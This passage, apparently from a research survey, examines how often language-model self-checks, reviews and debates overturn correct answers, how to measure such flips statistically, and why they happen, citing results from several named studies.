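Even prominent tests contain such mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes how experts reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and corrected 1,143 flawed items. Some corrections were to the wording or the worked solution, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong reference answers, and the review didn't measure flips.

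When flips are rare, a few wrong reference answers can greatly distort the measured harm rate. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 first answers match the reference, but in ten of those cases the reference is wrong. A check changes ten of the 940 truly right answers to wrong ones and corrects eight of the ten wrong answers. All 18 changes are recorded as harmful, so the measured harm rate is 18 out of 950, or 1.9%, while the true rate is 10 out of 940, or about 1.1%.

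It is worth having a person read all the changed answers, which are usually few enough for this to be practical. Reading only the recorded flips can only lower the measured harm rate, because it misses any real flips wrongly recorded as repairs or as changes from one wrong answer to another.

### How many answers are enough?

Even with accurate records, the counts vary from one sample of questions to the next. McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether a difference between flips and repairs could be due to chance. It ignores answers whose correctness didn't change and assumes that each of the others was equally likely to be a flip or a repair.

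Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 31 flips and 27 repairs, a split that 58 fair coin tosses could easily produce (p-value about 0.69). Llama-3.1-70B had 159 flips and 122 repairs on BoolQ (p-value about 0.03), so its fall in accuracy is less likely to be due to chance. The test applies only to the difference between the two counts, not to the number of flips.

The same test can compare two checkers, or a checker and its control, on answers that started out right. It uses only the answers that one of them flips and the other doesn't. In Reitich's experiment with 357 working programs, plain revision broke 28 and revision with material from a second model broke 100. The conclusion doesn't depend on how many programs broke in both runs. Even if none did, a split of 100 to 28 would be extremely unlikely by chance, and any overlap would make the result stronger.

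The textbook interval for a single harm rate (the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly when flips are rare. With two flips among 200 right answers, it runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, which Verma uses for pass rates, runs from 0.3% to 3.6% for the same data.

When no flips are seen, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the harm rate, *h*. The chance of seeing no flips among *n* independent right answers is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/*n*. OLMo-3-7B's zero flips among 533 right answers are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 0.6%. Dip and colleagues also report zero flips, but a gate sent only 3% of GSM8K answers, about 40, to be checked, so the limit on the check's own harm rate is 7% or more.

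Larger samples are needed to tell one small rate from another. Suppose we want to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%, using a separate group of right answers for each checker. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*h*₁(1 − *h*₁) + *h*₂(1 − *h*₂)] / (*h*₁ − *h*₂)²

right answers. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300. At a starting accuracy of 80%, that takes about 2,900 questions per group. The GSM8K test set has only 1,319.

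Other designs can need fewer:

| Comparison | Right answers needed |
|---|---|
| Two checkers on different answers | About 2,300 each |
| Two checkers on the same answers, with unrelated flips | About 2,300 |
| Two checkers on the same answers, if the worse one also flips everything the better one flips | About 800 |
| One checker with a true rate of 2%, against a fixed limit of 1% | About 1,000 |

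Chance flips make it much harder to tell two checkers apart. If a plain re-solve already flips 20% of right answers, and one checker adds one point to that and another adds two, the same formula shows that distinguishing 21% from 22% takes about 26,500 right answers per group. Using the same questions for both checkers and averaging repeated runs can greatly reduce that number. In Wang's example of 164 programming problems, these two steps together reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models from 11 points to between two and four. But averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

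Treating every answer as independent can also make a flip rate look more certain than it is. Hao and colleagues had 5,200 pairs of answers from 1,040 questions, and copies of one model are likely to make similar mistakes on the same question, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions. Zhang's intervals are based on one run and one way of extracting answers, so they leave out the variation that another run would bring.

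### What to report

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) proposes reporting the counts of each kind of change together with their denominators and intervals. With the problems above in mind, a report of harmful flips should state:

- how many first answers were right and how many were wrong, with the numbers of flips and repairs
- the same counts for a plain re-solve from the same first answers, and whether the model could see those answers
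- the model version, prompts, randomness settings, token limits and number of runs
- how many answers were unreadable or cut short on each pass, and how the scoring treated them
- which answer the system finally used, including any default when the checker gave no valid decision
- where the reference answers came from, and how many changed answers a person reviewed
- an interval for the harm rate, even if there were no flips, and a paired test for any comparison

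## Why does a checker overturn a right answer?

Chance and scoring mistakes explain only some harmful flips. To explain the rest, researchers have changed one part of a check at a time, such as the wording of the request or the reasons that come with it, and counted how many right answers the checker kept.

### The request suggests a mistake

People seldom ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they think is right. A model that has learned from human conversation may therefore treat the question as a sign that its answer is wrong. This explanation fits the experiment by Hao and colleagues, in which GPT-4o changed about twice as many answers when asked to "reconsider" as when simply asked to answer again.

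Zhang varied the strength of the hint by having eleven models each review a fixed set of their own answers to BoolQ's yes/no questions under five instructions. A neutral instruction told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other. The other two encouraged it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness, again one more strongly than the other. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral instruction least. Stronger urging to switch added more harmful flips than repairs.

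Part of the reason is that a model whose answers are mostly right has few wrong ones to fix. If a model gets 85% of yes/no questions right and an instruction makes it change some of its answers at random, about 85 of every 100 changes will be harmful flips, and the other 15 will correct wrong answers. Urging the model to switch makes it change more answers without helping it tell which ones are wrong.

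But the instructions to keep the answer lowered accuracy more than the neutral one did, and they should have been the safest if the hint were the whole problem. Perhaps they blocked more repairs than flips. Zhang gives no intervals for the five averages, so the difference could also be noise.

Neutral wording gave better results in earlier work. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) removed negative phrases from the request, asked models only to check whether the answer was correct, and set the temperature to 0. Every model it tested improved. The negative wording had a large effect on GPT and Llama models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but on another set of questions it affected only the GPT models. So leading wording can cause flips, though not in every model or on every task, and Zhang's results show that neutral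 wording doesn't guarantee a gain.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024; a different Zhang) looked for explanations in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, testing models including OpenAI's o1 and several versions of Llama. On simple factual questions, they found that a request to self-correct made models waver in their intermediate and final answers, and biased them towards the prompt. On more complex tasks, they compare the failures to human cognitive biases. That comparison describes the behaviour more than it explains it, but the wavering fits a measurement by the first Zhang. In one of the eleven models, Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the right answer fell on a substantial share of questions after the request to review, although it had received no new evidence.

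### A persuasive argument for a wrong answer

A reviewer that rejects an answer usually gives reasons, which may sound good even when they are wrong. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such reasons make a model give up a right answer, using 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The researchers had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong option. In a new conversation, the same model answered the question without seeing the argument. If it was right, they showed it the argument, briefly introduced as reasoning that supported another choice, and asked again.

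One version left the argument anonymous, and another added a note that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session. The table gives the share of right answers that flipped in each version, averaged over the four lengths.

| Model | Anonymous argument | "Produced by you" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
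| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The note increased flips in every model, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B, even though the argument stayed the same. This matters for self-review, where the objection really does come from the model.

These percentages are much higher than the harm rate of an ordinary check because every right answer was challenged with an argument against it. In terms of the stages described earlier, the experiment sets the false-alarm rate to 100% and measures how often right answers are then overturned. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of right answers and argued as persuasively as in this experiment, the harm rate would be about 1.2% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

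Nikeghbal and colleagues designed the experiment to separate the content of an argument from the social pressure of someone disagreeing. They probably did not fully succeed, because the introduction itself includes the claim that there is a case for another answer, and they ran no control with the introduction but no real argument. One-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of right answers on average and ten-sentence arguments 50.2%, which suggests that the mere presence of an objection causes many of the flips. The effect of length varied by model. The two smaller Qwen models flipped about ten points more often with the longest arguments, while the most stable models flipped slightly less often.

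The researchers also had models argue against one another. Differences between the models facing the arguments explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while differences between the models writing them explained only 12.0%. When the researchers used the most effective argument for each question, the flip rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's barely changed. Some of that rise comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose arguments by how many of these same models each had flipped. GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% of the chosen arguments and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.7%, partly because Llama-3.1-8B had refused to write 41% of the arguments requested of it, though refusing to argue for wrong answers did not protect it from being persuaded by such arguments.

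Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes across both versions. A model can test an objection to a sum by redoing the sum, but it has no such test for a moral argument. Answers that flipped had also originally contained more hedging, so some may have been close to guesses.

All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, and models that reason before replying may resist the arguments better. The experiment also didn't measure repairs, where a wrong answer is made right, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score even though it would be impossible to correct.

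### Invented errors and changed questions

When a model reviews its own work, any objection has to come from the model itself. Dip and colleagues read through logged attempts and sorted the outcomes into four types. The first two, solutions cut short by the token limit and slips in arithmetic or algebra, are usually repairable. The third, which they call "incorrect reinterpretation", produces harmful flips because the second pass invents an error or changes the meaning of the problem, as the reviewer did when it insisted that some of the 17 circles must coincide. The fourth, a "shared misconception", produces missed errors because both passes make the same mistake.

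One problem showed a graph of a cross-country race and asked which student had the greatest average speed, but the second pass answered a different question. Another problem asked where a heifer's master lives, and overthinking during the check overturned a short, correct answer. Dip and colleagues don't count how often each of the four types occurs, so these cases only show how flips happen.

Their comparison of three review instructions gives some indirect evidence about invented errors. A Qwen model attempted 2,000 competition problems in mathematics and got 1,577 right. It then reviewed each attempt in three ways, with these results:

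| Instruction | Repairs | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the solution, check every step and revise if needed | 265 | 47 |
| Find the earliest concrete error, or state that there is none, then recompute | 248 | 29 |
| Carry out at least two specific tests of the answer, and keep it if it passes | 274 | 24 |

Requiring specific tests roughly halved the flips compared with the first instruction, without reducing repairs. We would expect this if many flips begin with objections that a concrete test would dispel, but the instructions differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that they do. In pilot runs, solving the problem again independently caused substantially more harmful changes than any of these reviews, which also suggests that a useful check has to test the answer, not just produce another one.

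Such tests require something to check the answer against. A model can substitute a number back into an equation, but for a commonsense question such as where a heifer's master lives, it can't do much except think again. On CommonsenseQA, the same instruction to run specific tests flipped 5.9% of all answers and lowered accuracy.

### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

A model that never changes an answer avoids flips but also makes no repairs. Yang and colleagues therefore measure two abilities separately. Their Confidence Level is the share of right answers that stay right, 1 − *h*, and their Critique Score is the repair rate, *r*.

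They asked Llama3-8B for second answers in three ways. One request only repeated the question. Another told the model that its answer was likely to be correct before asking for a final answer, and the third asked "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider. On BoolQ, where 62.3% of its first answers were right, the measured rates imply the following results for every 1,000 questions:

| Request | Harm rate | Repair rate | Harmful flips | Wrong answers still wrong | Change in accuracy |
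|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated | 14.0% | 29.8% | 87 | 265 | +2.5 points |
| "Likely to be correct" | 3.9% | 8.9% | 24 | 343 | +0.9 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 45.4% | 62.3% | 283 | 142 | −4.8 points |

The first row is a rough control. Compared with it, reassurance led to fewer flips and fewer repairs, and doubt led to more of both. On GSM8K, doubt raised the harm rate from 8.3% to 22.3% but the repair rate only from 44.9% to 47.9%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they put worked examples in the prompt. Examples of a model keeping a right answer reduced both rates, and examples of a model correcting a wrong one raised both.

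These results look like the effect of a single dial, the model's readiness to change its answer. If that were all, a model that flipped more right answers than another would also repair more wrong ones. But on GSM8K, GLM4-9B flipped 12.1% of its right answers and repaired 19.0% of its wrong ones, so it did worse than Llama3-8B on both counts. Models must also differ in how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, or in how well they replace the wrong ones. (The repair rate alone can't separate the two.)

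In experiments with the older Llama2-7B, training only on examples of keeping a right answer produced a model that flipped 0.9% of its right answers on BoolQ and repaired 1.0% of its wrong ones. Training only on corrections produced a model that flipped 98.7% and repaired 98.9%. This second model had a nearly perfect Critique Score, but it had only learned to reverse its answers. On yes/no questions, a high repair rate is therefore evidence of skill only if the harm rate is much lower.

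Training on a mixture of both kinds of example gave a harm rate of 16.3% and a repair rate of 57.8%, compared with 24.2% and 42.8% for ordinary training on questions and answers. The mixture improved both rates, which none of the changes in wording had done. On MMLU, however, it reduced flips but also lowered the repair rate, from 28.6% to 24.0%. These models are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the result shows that better judgement is different from greater readiness to change.

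### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Some models give up right answers easily, but *Verification Mirage* found that models checking their own answers to questions about medical images were usually more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Six small open models that take both images and text as input answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged its own answers in a new conversation. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted was higher than the share of right answers rejected. Nearly half of all the verdicts (48.5%) were wrong.

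The models were especially likely to pass their own mistakes. In another test, each model judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of passing a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it.

The checkers seem to have approved wrong answers because they made the same mistake twice. When a model solved the question again without seeing its wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Bias toward their own work can't explain the wrong approvals, because the checkers weren't told which answers were theirs. The image often made no difference to the verdict, whether the answer was right or wrong. Replacing it with a similar one from the same dataset left 66.4% of the wrong approvals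 and 70.4% of the right ones unchanged.

Repeating the check didn't help much. After five rounds of answering and checking, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the checker. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. But the 71.0% isn't typical of all checking. Five of the models approved wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

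### When flips outnumber missed errors

The medical checkers were given one plausible answer and nothing against it, while the models in *Who Flips?* were given an argument for a rival answer. A model that can't tell whether an answer is right may accept whichever claim it read last, which would explain both the medical checkers' missed errors and the flips in *Who Flips?*. No experiment has tested this directly, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

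The starting accuracy matters as well. If *d* is the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, there are more harmful flips than missed errors when

*ah* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

If a checker misses 71% of errors and half of the answers start out right, flips outnumber missed errors only when the harm rate is above 71%. If 90% start out right, a harm rate above 7.9% is enough. A checker that mostly missed errors with an old model may therefore mostly cause flips with a better one. Llama-3.1-70B's flips came fairly close to outnumbering its missed errors on BoolQ, where its review flipped 159 right answers and left 227 wrong ones in place.

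A change in wording can also take a system past that point. For Llama3-8B on BoolQ, reassurance left 343 wrong answers in place and caused 24 flips, while "Are you sure?" left 142 and caused 283. Neither wording gave the model new information about which answers were wrong, so the model could reduce one kind of failure only by increasing the other.

To reduce both, the check has to add evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* tried this on answers that the checkers had already passed. Where a fresh attempt disagreed with the answer, the model stated the smallest visible difference between the two, and a new session examined the image for that difference without seeing either answer. The test rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers (2,809) and 12.1% of the right ones (1,064). This set contained many errors, and at the same two rates the test would reject more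 right answers than wrong ones if over two-thirds of the answers it examined were right.

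## How often does a second pass flip a finished answer?

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains, including about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonsenseQA. In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure to see where these gains came from. A model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, and answered again using the feedback, for at most two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference. In the other, the model decided on its own whether to keep its answer. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA sets, GPT-4 on 200 questions from each, and both models on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts.

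| Model and task | First answer | Loop stops when right | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The gains vanished when the model decided which answers to revise, because it then changed right answers as well as wrong ones. If reference answers are used to prevent changes to right answers, a model needs little skill at revising to improve its score on a multiple-choice test. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. Starting from 75.8% right, blind guessing among the remaining options, with two more tries at each wrong answer, would raise the score to about 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

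Without that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 38.1% in the first round. The review must have flipped at least half of the right answers, and the harm rate could have been as high as 82%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often sound relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems easily pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its answers through both rounds, and flips outnumbered repairs among the rest. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, so the harm rate was at most about 17%.

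Two other models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, also lost accuracy under each of three feedback requests. With one request, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. The smallest loss was half a point, for GPT-4 Turbo, which is a single answer out of 200.

Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a weak first prompt. In CommonGen-Hard, a constrained writing task, the review request explained the task more fully than the original request did. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But when the researchers put the fuller instructions in the original request, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

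### Twenty-nine open models

All of those models are now old. Zhang is more recent and much broader, covering 29 models with downloadable weights and up to 123 billion parameters. Each model reviewed its own answers once, without outside help. The tests were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which has 2,246 yes/no questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some models lack a result on one test, leaving 82 combinations of model and test. The table summarises the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

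| Test | Models | Accuracy fell | Changed by less than a point | Median change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 18 | −0.6 | −60.9 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 17 | +0.1 | −12.1 | +25.6 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 10 | +0.1 | −41.2 | +27.6 |

Accuracy on BoolQ usually fell after the second pass, but 12 of the 20 drops were smaller than one point. The models had answered 78% to 91% of the questions correctly at first, so they had few mistakes to fix.

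Many starting scores on GSM8K are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-70B started at 35.5%, half the 71.0% that the much smaller Llama3-8B reached in tests by Yang and colleagues, and Gemma-3-27B started at 21.2%. At least one run allowed only 256 tokens per answer, so the reviews may have repaired many answers that were wrong only because they were incomplete or badly formatted. If so, these results make reviewing look safer than it would be after a properly run first attempt.

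The extreme results also need careful interpretation. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. Uncertainty alone wouldn't produce a score that low. The model must have systematically reversed its answers or, more likely, given answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

An absence of flips can be just as misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all scored 84.77% on Corr2Cause before the review, which strongly suggests that all three gave the same answer to nearly every question. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 84.77% afterwards. They probably had few or no flips, but only because they kept giving the same answer almost regardless of the question.

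Zhang gives all four outcomes for six combinations, including the two Llama results discussed earlier. The other four have much lower harm rates than the 19.1% of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model and test | Harmful flips | Repairs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 | 96 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 | 130 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 | 301 | 3.3% |
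| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 | 213 | 3.4% |

Repairs outnumbered flips by more than two to one in each of these. But Zhang picked them as illustrations, so they are not a substitute for an average over the panel.

Zhang also warns that the records are incomplete. Only two of the 82 combinations, both on GSM8K, have paired records that allowed a direct check of the counts, and the models didn't all run under the same settings. In the main panel, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 36.1%, but in a separate set of runs it fell from about 35.5% to 8.3%. Zhang can't establish how the two results are related. The number of models that lost accuracy on each test is therefore a rough guide to how common a loss is, and a different set-up could change it considerably.

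### One model that checks every answer

Dip and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, but recorded its behavior in more detail. The model had 4,096 tokens for its first attempt. If it hadn't given a final answer by then, a short extra call extracted one from the unfinished reasoning. The second pass could use another 4,096 tokens.

On 2,000 competition problems, the three review instructions compared earlier all raised accuracy, from 78.9% to between 89.8% and 91.4%, with harm rates of 1.5% to 3.0%. The instruction to run specific tests produced the highest accuracy and the lowest harm rate.

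The researchers then had the model run such tests on every answer in three other question sets. MATH500 has 500 competition problems. The harm and repair rates here are calculated from the published accuracies and overall flip rates.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overall flip rate | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.0% | 75.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 46% |
| GSM8K | 93.4% | 93.4% | 1.25% | 1.3% | 19% |
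| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 72.3% | 5.94% | 7.8% | 8% |

GSM8K had the lowest harm rate, but checking did not improve accuracy there because so few answers were wrong at first. On CommonsenseQA, the model was about as likely to make a right answer wrong as to fix a wrong one. Because it started with three times as many right answers as wrong ones, checking caused about 73 harmful flips and 22 repairs among 1,221 questions.

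The gain of 16.5 points on MATH500 looks like strong evidence for checking, but all of it came from answers that the token limit had cut short:

| First attempt | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 273 | 268 | 267 |
| Cut short | 227 | 27 | About 110 |

Only five of the model's 273 finished answers were wrong, and checking them all left it with one fewer right answer. As on GSM8K, the second pass helped mostly by finishing solutions that had hit the length limit. Doubling that limit on the first attempt had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 76.0% without a second pass and therefore without flips.

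The overall flip rate of 2.2% is 11 flips in 500 answers. At most six of these were among the finished attempts, because the check could repair no more than five answers there and the net loss was one. The remaining flips, at least five, were among the 27 right answers from unfinished attempts, a harm rate of at least 18%. These counts are averages over two runs of the check. Answers drawn from unfinished reasoning are presumably often lucky guesses, which a second attempt may not repeat.

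### Tasks where a model can test its answer

The poor result on CommonsenseQA fits the earlier suggestion that a second pass needs something to test the answer against. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks with this in mind. In one, SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only takes substitution. The paper also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Five models, all at temperature 0, answered and then revised their answers without outside help.

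The paper gives each outcome as a share of all answers. Dividing the flips by the answers that started out right gives these harm rates:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple-choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
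| Gemini Pro | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

The harm rates on HLE are startling, and the paper's figures make them easy to miss. Right-to-wrong flips never exceeded 9.3% of all answers, and accuracy rose for all five models. But the models had few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, and only 2.5% of the questions were right both before and after the review. It finished at 13.5% because the review turned 11% of all its answers from wrong to right.

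Much of this is probably chance. HLE is so hard that many of the right answers must have been guesses. If the second answers were fresh draws, the repair rate would equal the starting accuracy, as in the earlier example of chance flips. For the four weaker models, the repair rate on HLE was between 10% and 19%, always within four points of the starting accuracy. Their harm rates were lower than fresh draws would give, so the first answer had some influence on the second. Measuring how much the critique added would require a plain re-solve for comparison. The counts are also small. Claude Haiku 4.5's 11% was probably about 22 answers, since its percentages move in steps of half a point.

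SAT is much better evidence that a checkable answer is safer. Four of the five models flipped less than 1% of their right answers on it, while repairing between 57% and 100% of their wrong ones. However, the models revised their SAT answers directly, while on BBEH and HLE they first had to write a critique, which may itself encourage false alarms. Stav and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't affect their comparison of accuracy before and after revision on each test. It could still affect a comparison of harm rates between tests.

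A comparison within BBEH avoids that problem. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy it was to verify answers in each sub-task. Accuracy gains were larger in sub-tasks with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Sub-tasks that were hard to verify and required little reasoning, such as recommending a film, tended to gain nothing or lose accuracy. These results cover only net gains, so they can't show whether the easily verified sub-tasks had fewer harmful flips or more repairs.

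The results also cover a model with no signal to stop revising. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that revises this often will replace good clues too, but these changes aren't harmful flips as defined here because a clue isn't simply right or wrong.

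Few flip counts exist for the strongest models. Zhang's panel has no commercial models, and Dip and colleagues tested only Qwen3-4B. The closest these studies come to a flip count for a frontier model is the result for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Google has released newer models since. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had very low harm rates, but it had also started with 81% to 97% of the answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost over a quarter of its right answers on the much harder HLE, so a low harm rate on one test may not carry over to questions near the limit of what a model can do.

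### Models that debate

In a debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. A majority vote then decides the final answer. Each model checks the others' answers, and can change its own answer from right to wrong after reading them.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Some groups were three copies of one model and others were mixed. Each group debated for two rounds on 100 questions from each of three tests, with five repetitions. The vote after the debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers for all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K.

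Many of these changes are within the measurement uncertainty, which is typically about two points either way for each score. The clearest losses came in groups with a Mistral model. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. The group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, so at least 30% of its right answers became wrong. The scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini never changed by more than 0.8 points. Wynn and colleagues report that models often gave up right answers in response to the others' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments rather than challenge them.

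A majority vote prevents some of these flips, but it protects a divided group much less than a united one. Suppose three models debate, and each one that starts out right has a 10% chance of abandoning its answer, while each one that starts out wrong has a 40% chance of correcting it. If all three start out right, the group's answer flips only if at least two of them switch, which happens about 3% of the time. If only two start out right, the group's answer flips about 12% of the time. Flips are probably more common than this for divided groups in real debates, because the calculation treats the changes as independent and debaters influence one another.

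Whether debate seems to help depends heavily on the comparison. On GSM8K, three copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.2% after debating, compared with 76.4% for a single copy and 87.6% for a simple vote among the three copies' first answers. Debate therefore lowered the group's accuracy by 3.4 points. Comparing the group only with a single copy hides this loss, because voting among three answers already raises accuracy without debate.

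Huang and colleagues had found the same thing with GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test. Three copies of the model that debated for two rounds produced nine answers in all and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for one copy. A plain vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Neither comparison separates persuasion from the effect of being asked again. Copies of GPT-4o flipped many right answers even in Hao and colleagues' control, where they saw no other answers, so some of the losses in a debate would probably occur even if the debaters never read one another's arguments.

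### Checkers with outside evidence

A checker that relies on an exact rule should raise fewer false alarms than a model that rereads its own work. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes one for symbolic mathematics. While a model writes its solution, a program finds each equation and uses a computer algebra system to compare the two sides at sample values. If they disagree, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a note that the step is wrong, usually with the two conflicting numbers, and lets the model continue. It doesn't supply the correct step and intervenes at most three times per problem.

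Three open models each attempted 2,700 problems five times with the checker and five times without it. With the checker, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Almost all of the gain came from answers containing an equation that the checker could flag as wrong. Accuracy on the other answers stayed about the same, as expected, since the checker had nothing to flag.

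The runs with and without the checker were separate attempts, so the gains can't be broken down into flips and repairs. Some indirect evidence suggests that flips were rare. The researchers grouped the problems by how reliably each model solved them without the checker, and accuracy barely changed on those a model already solved consistently. These problems left almost nothing to repair, so frequent flips would have clearly lowered accuracy.

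An exact rule can still raise a false alarm if the program applies it to the wrong thing. A solver who writes "x² = 2x" may be stating a condition to find *x*, not claiming that the two sides are always equal. The equation would then fail the numerical test although the solver has made no mistake. The program filters out many such equations, for example those with different variables on each side, but it could miss this one because both sides have the same variable. Missed errors are probably much more common than false alarms, since the program can't detect a misread question or a bad strategy if the algebra is correct.

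A check can draw its evidence from source files instead of a fixed rule. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 check their own work on long office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files. Each model made ten attempts at each task. A checker built on the same model then looked for claims on which the attempts differed and tested them against the source files. A separate session looked for mistakes in the claims that all ten shared. In the paper's illustration, three attempts all give a company's revenue in dollars, but the source file shows that the figure is in euros.

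Choosing the best of ten attempts and then revising it raised the average score over five sets of tasks by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt. Choosing accounts for about 4 points of each gain, and revising for the rest. A checker with the same access to the files but without the set procedure and written checking advice achieved only about half of the gain from choosing.

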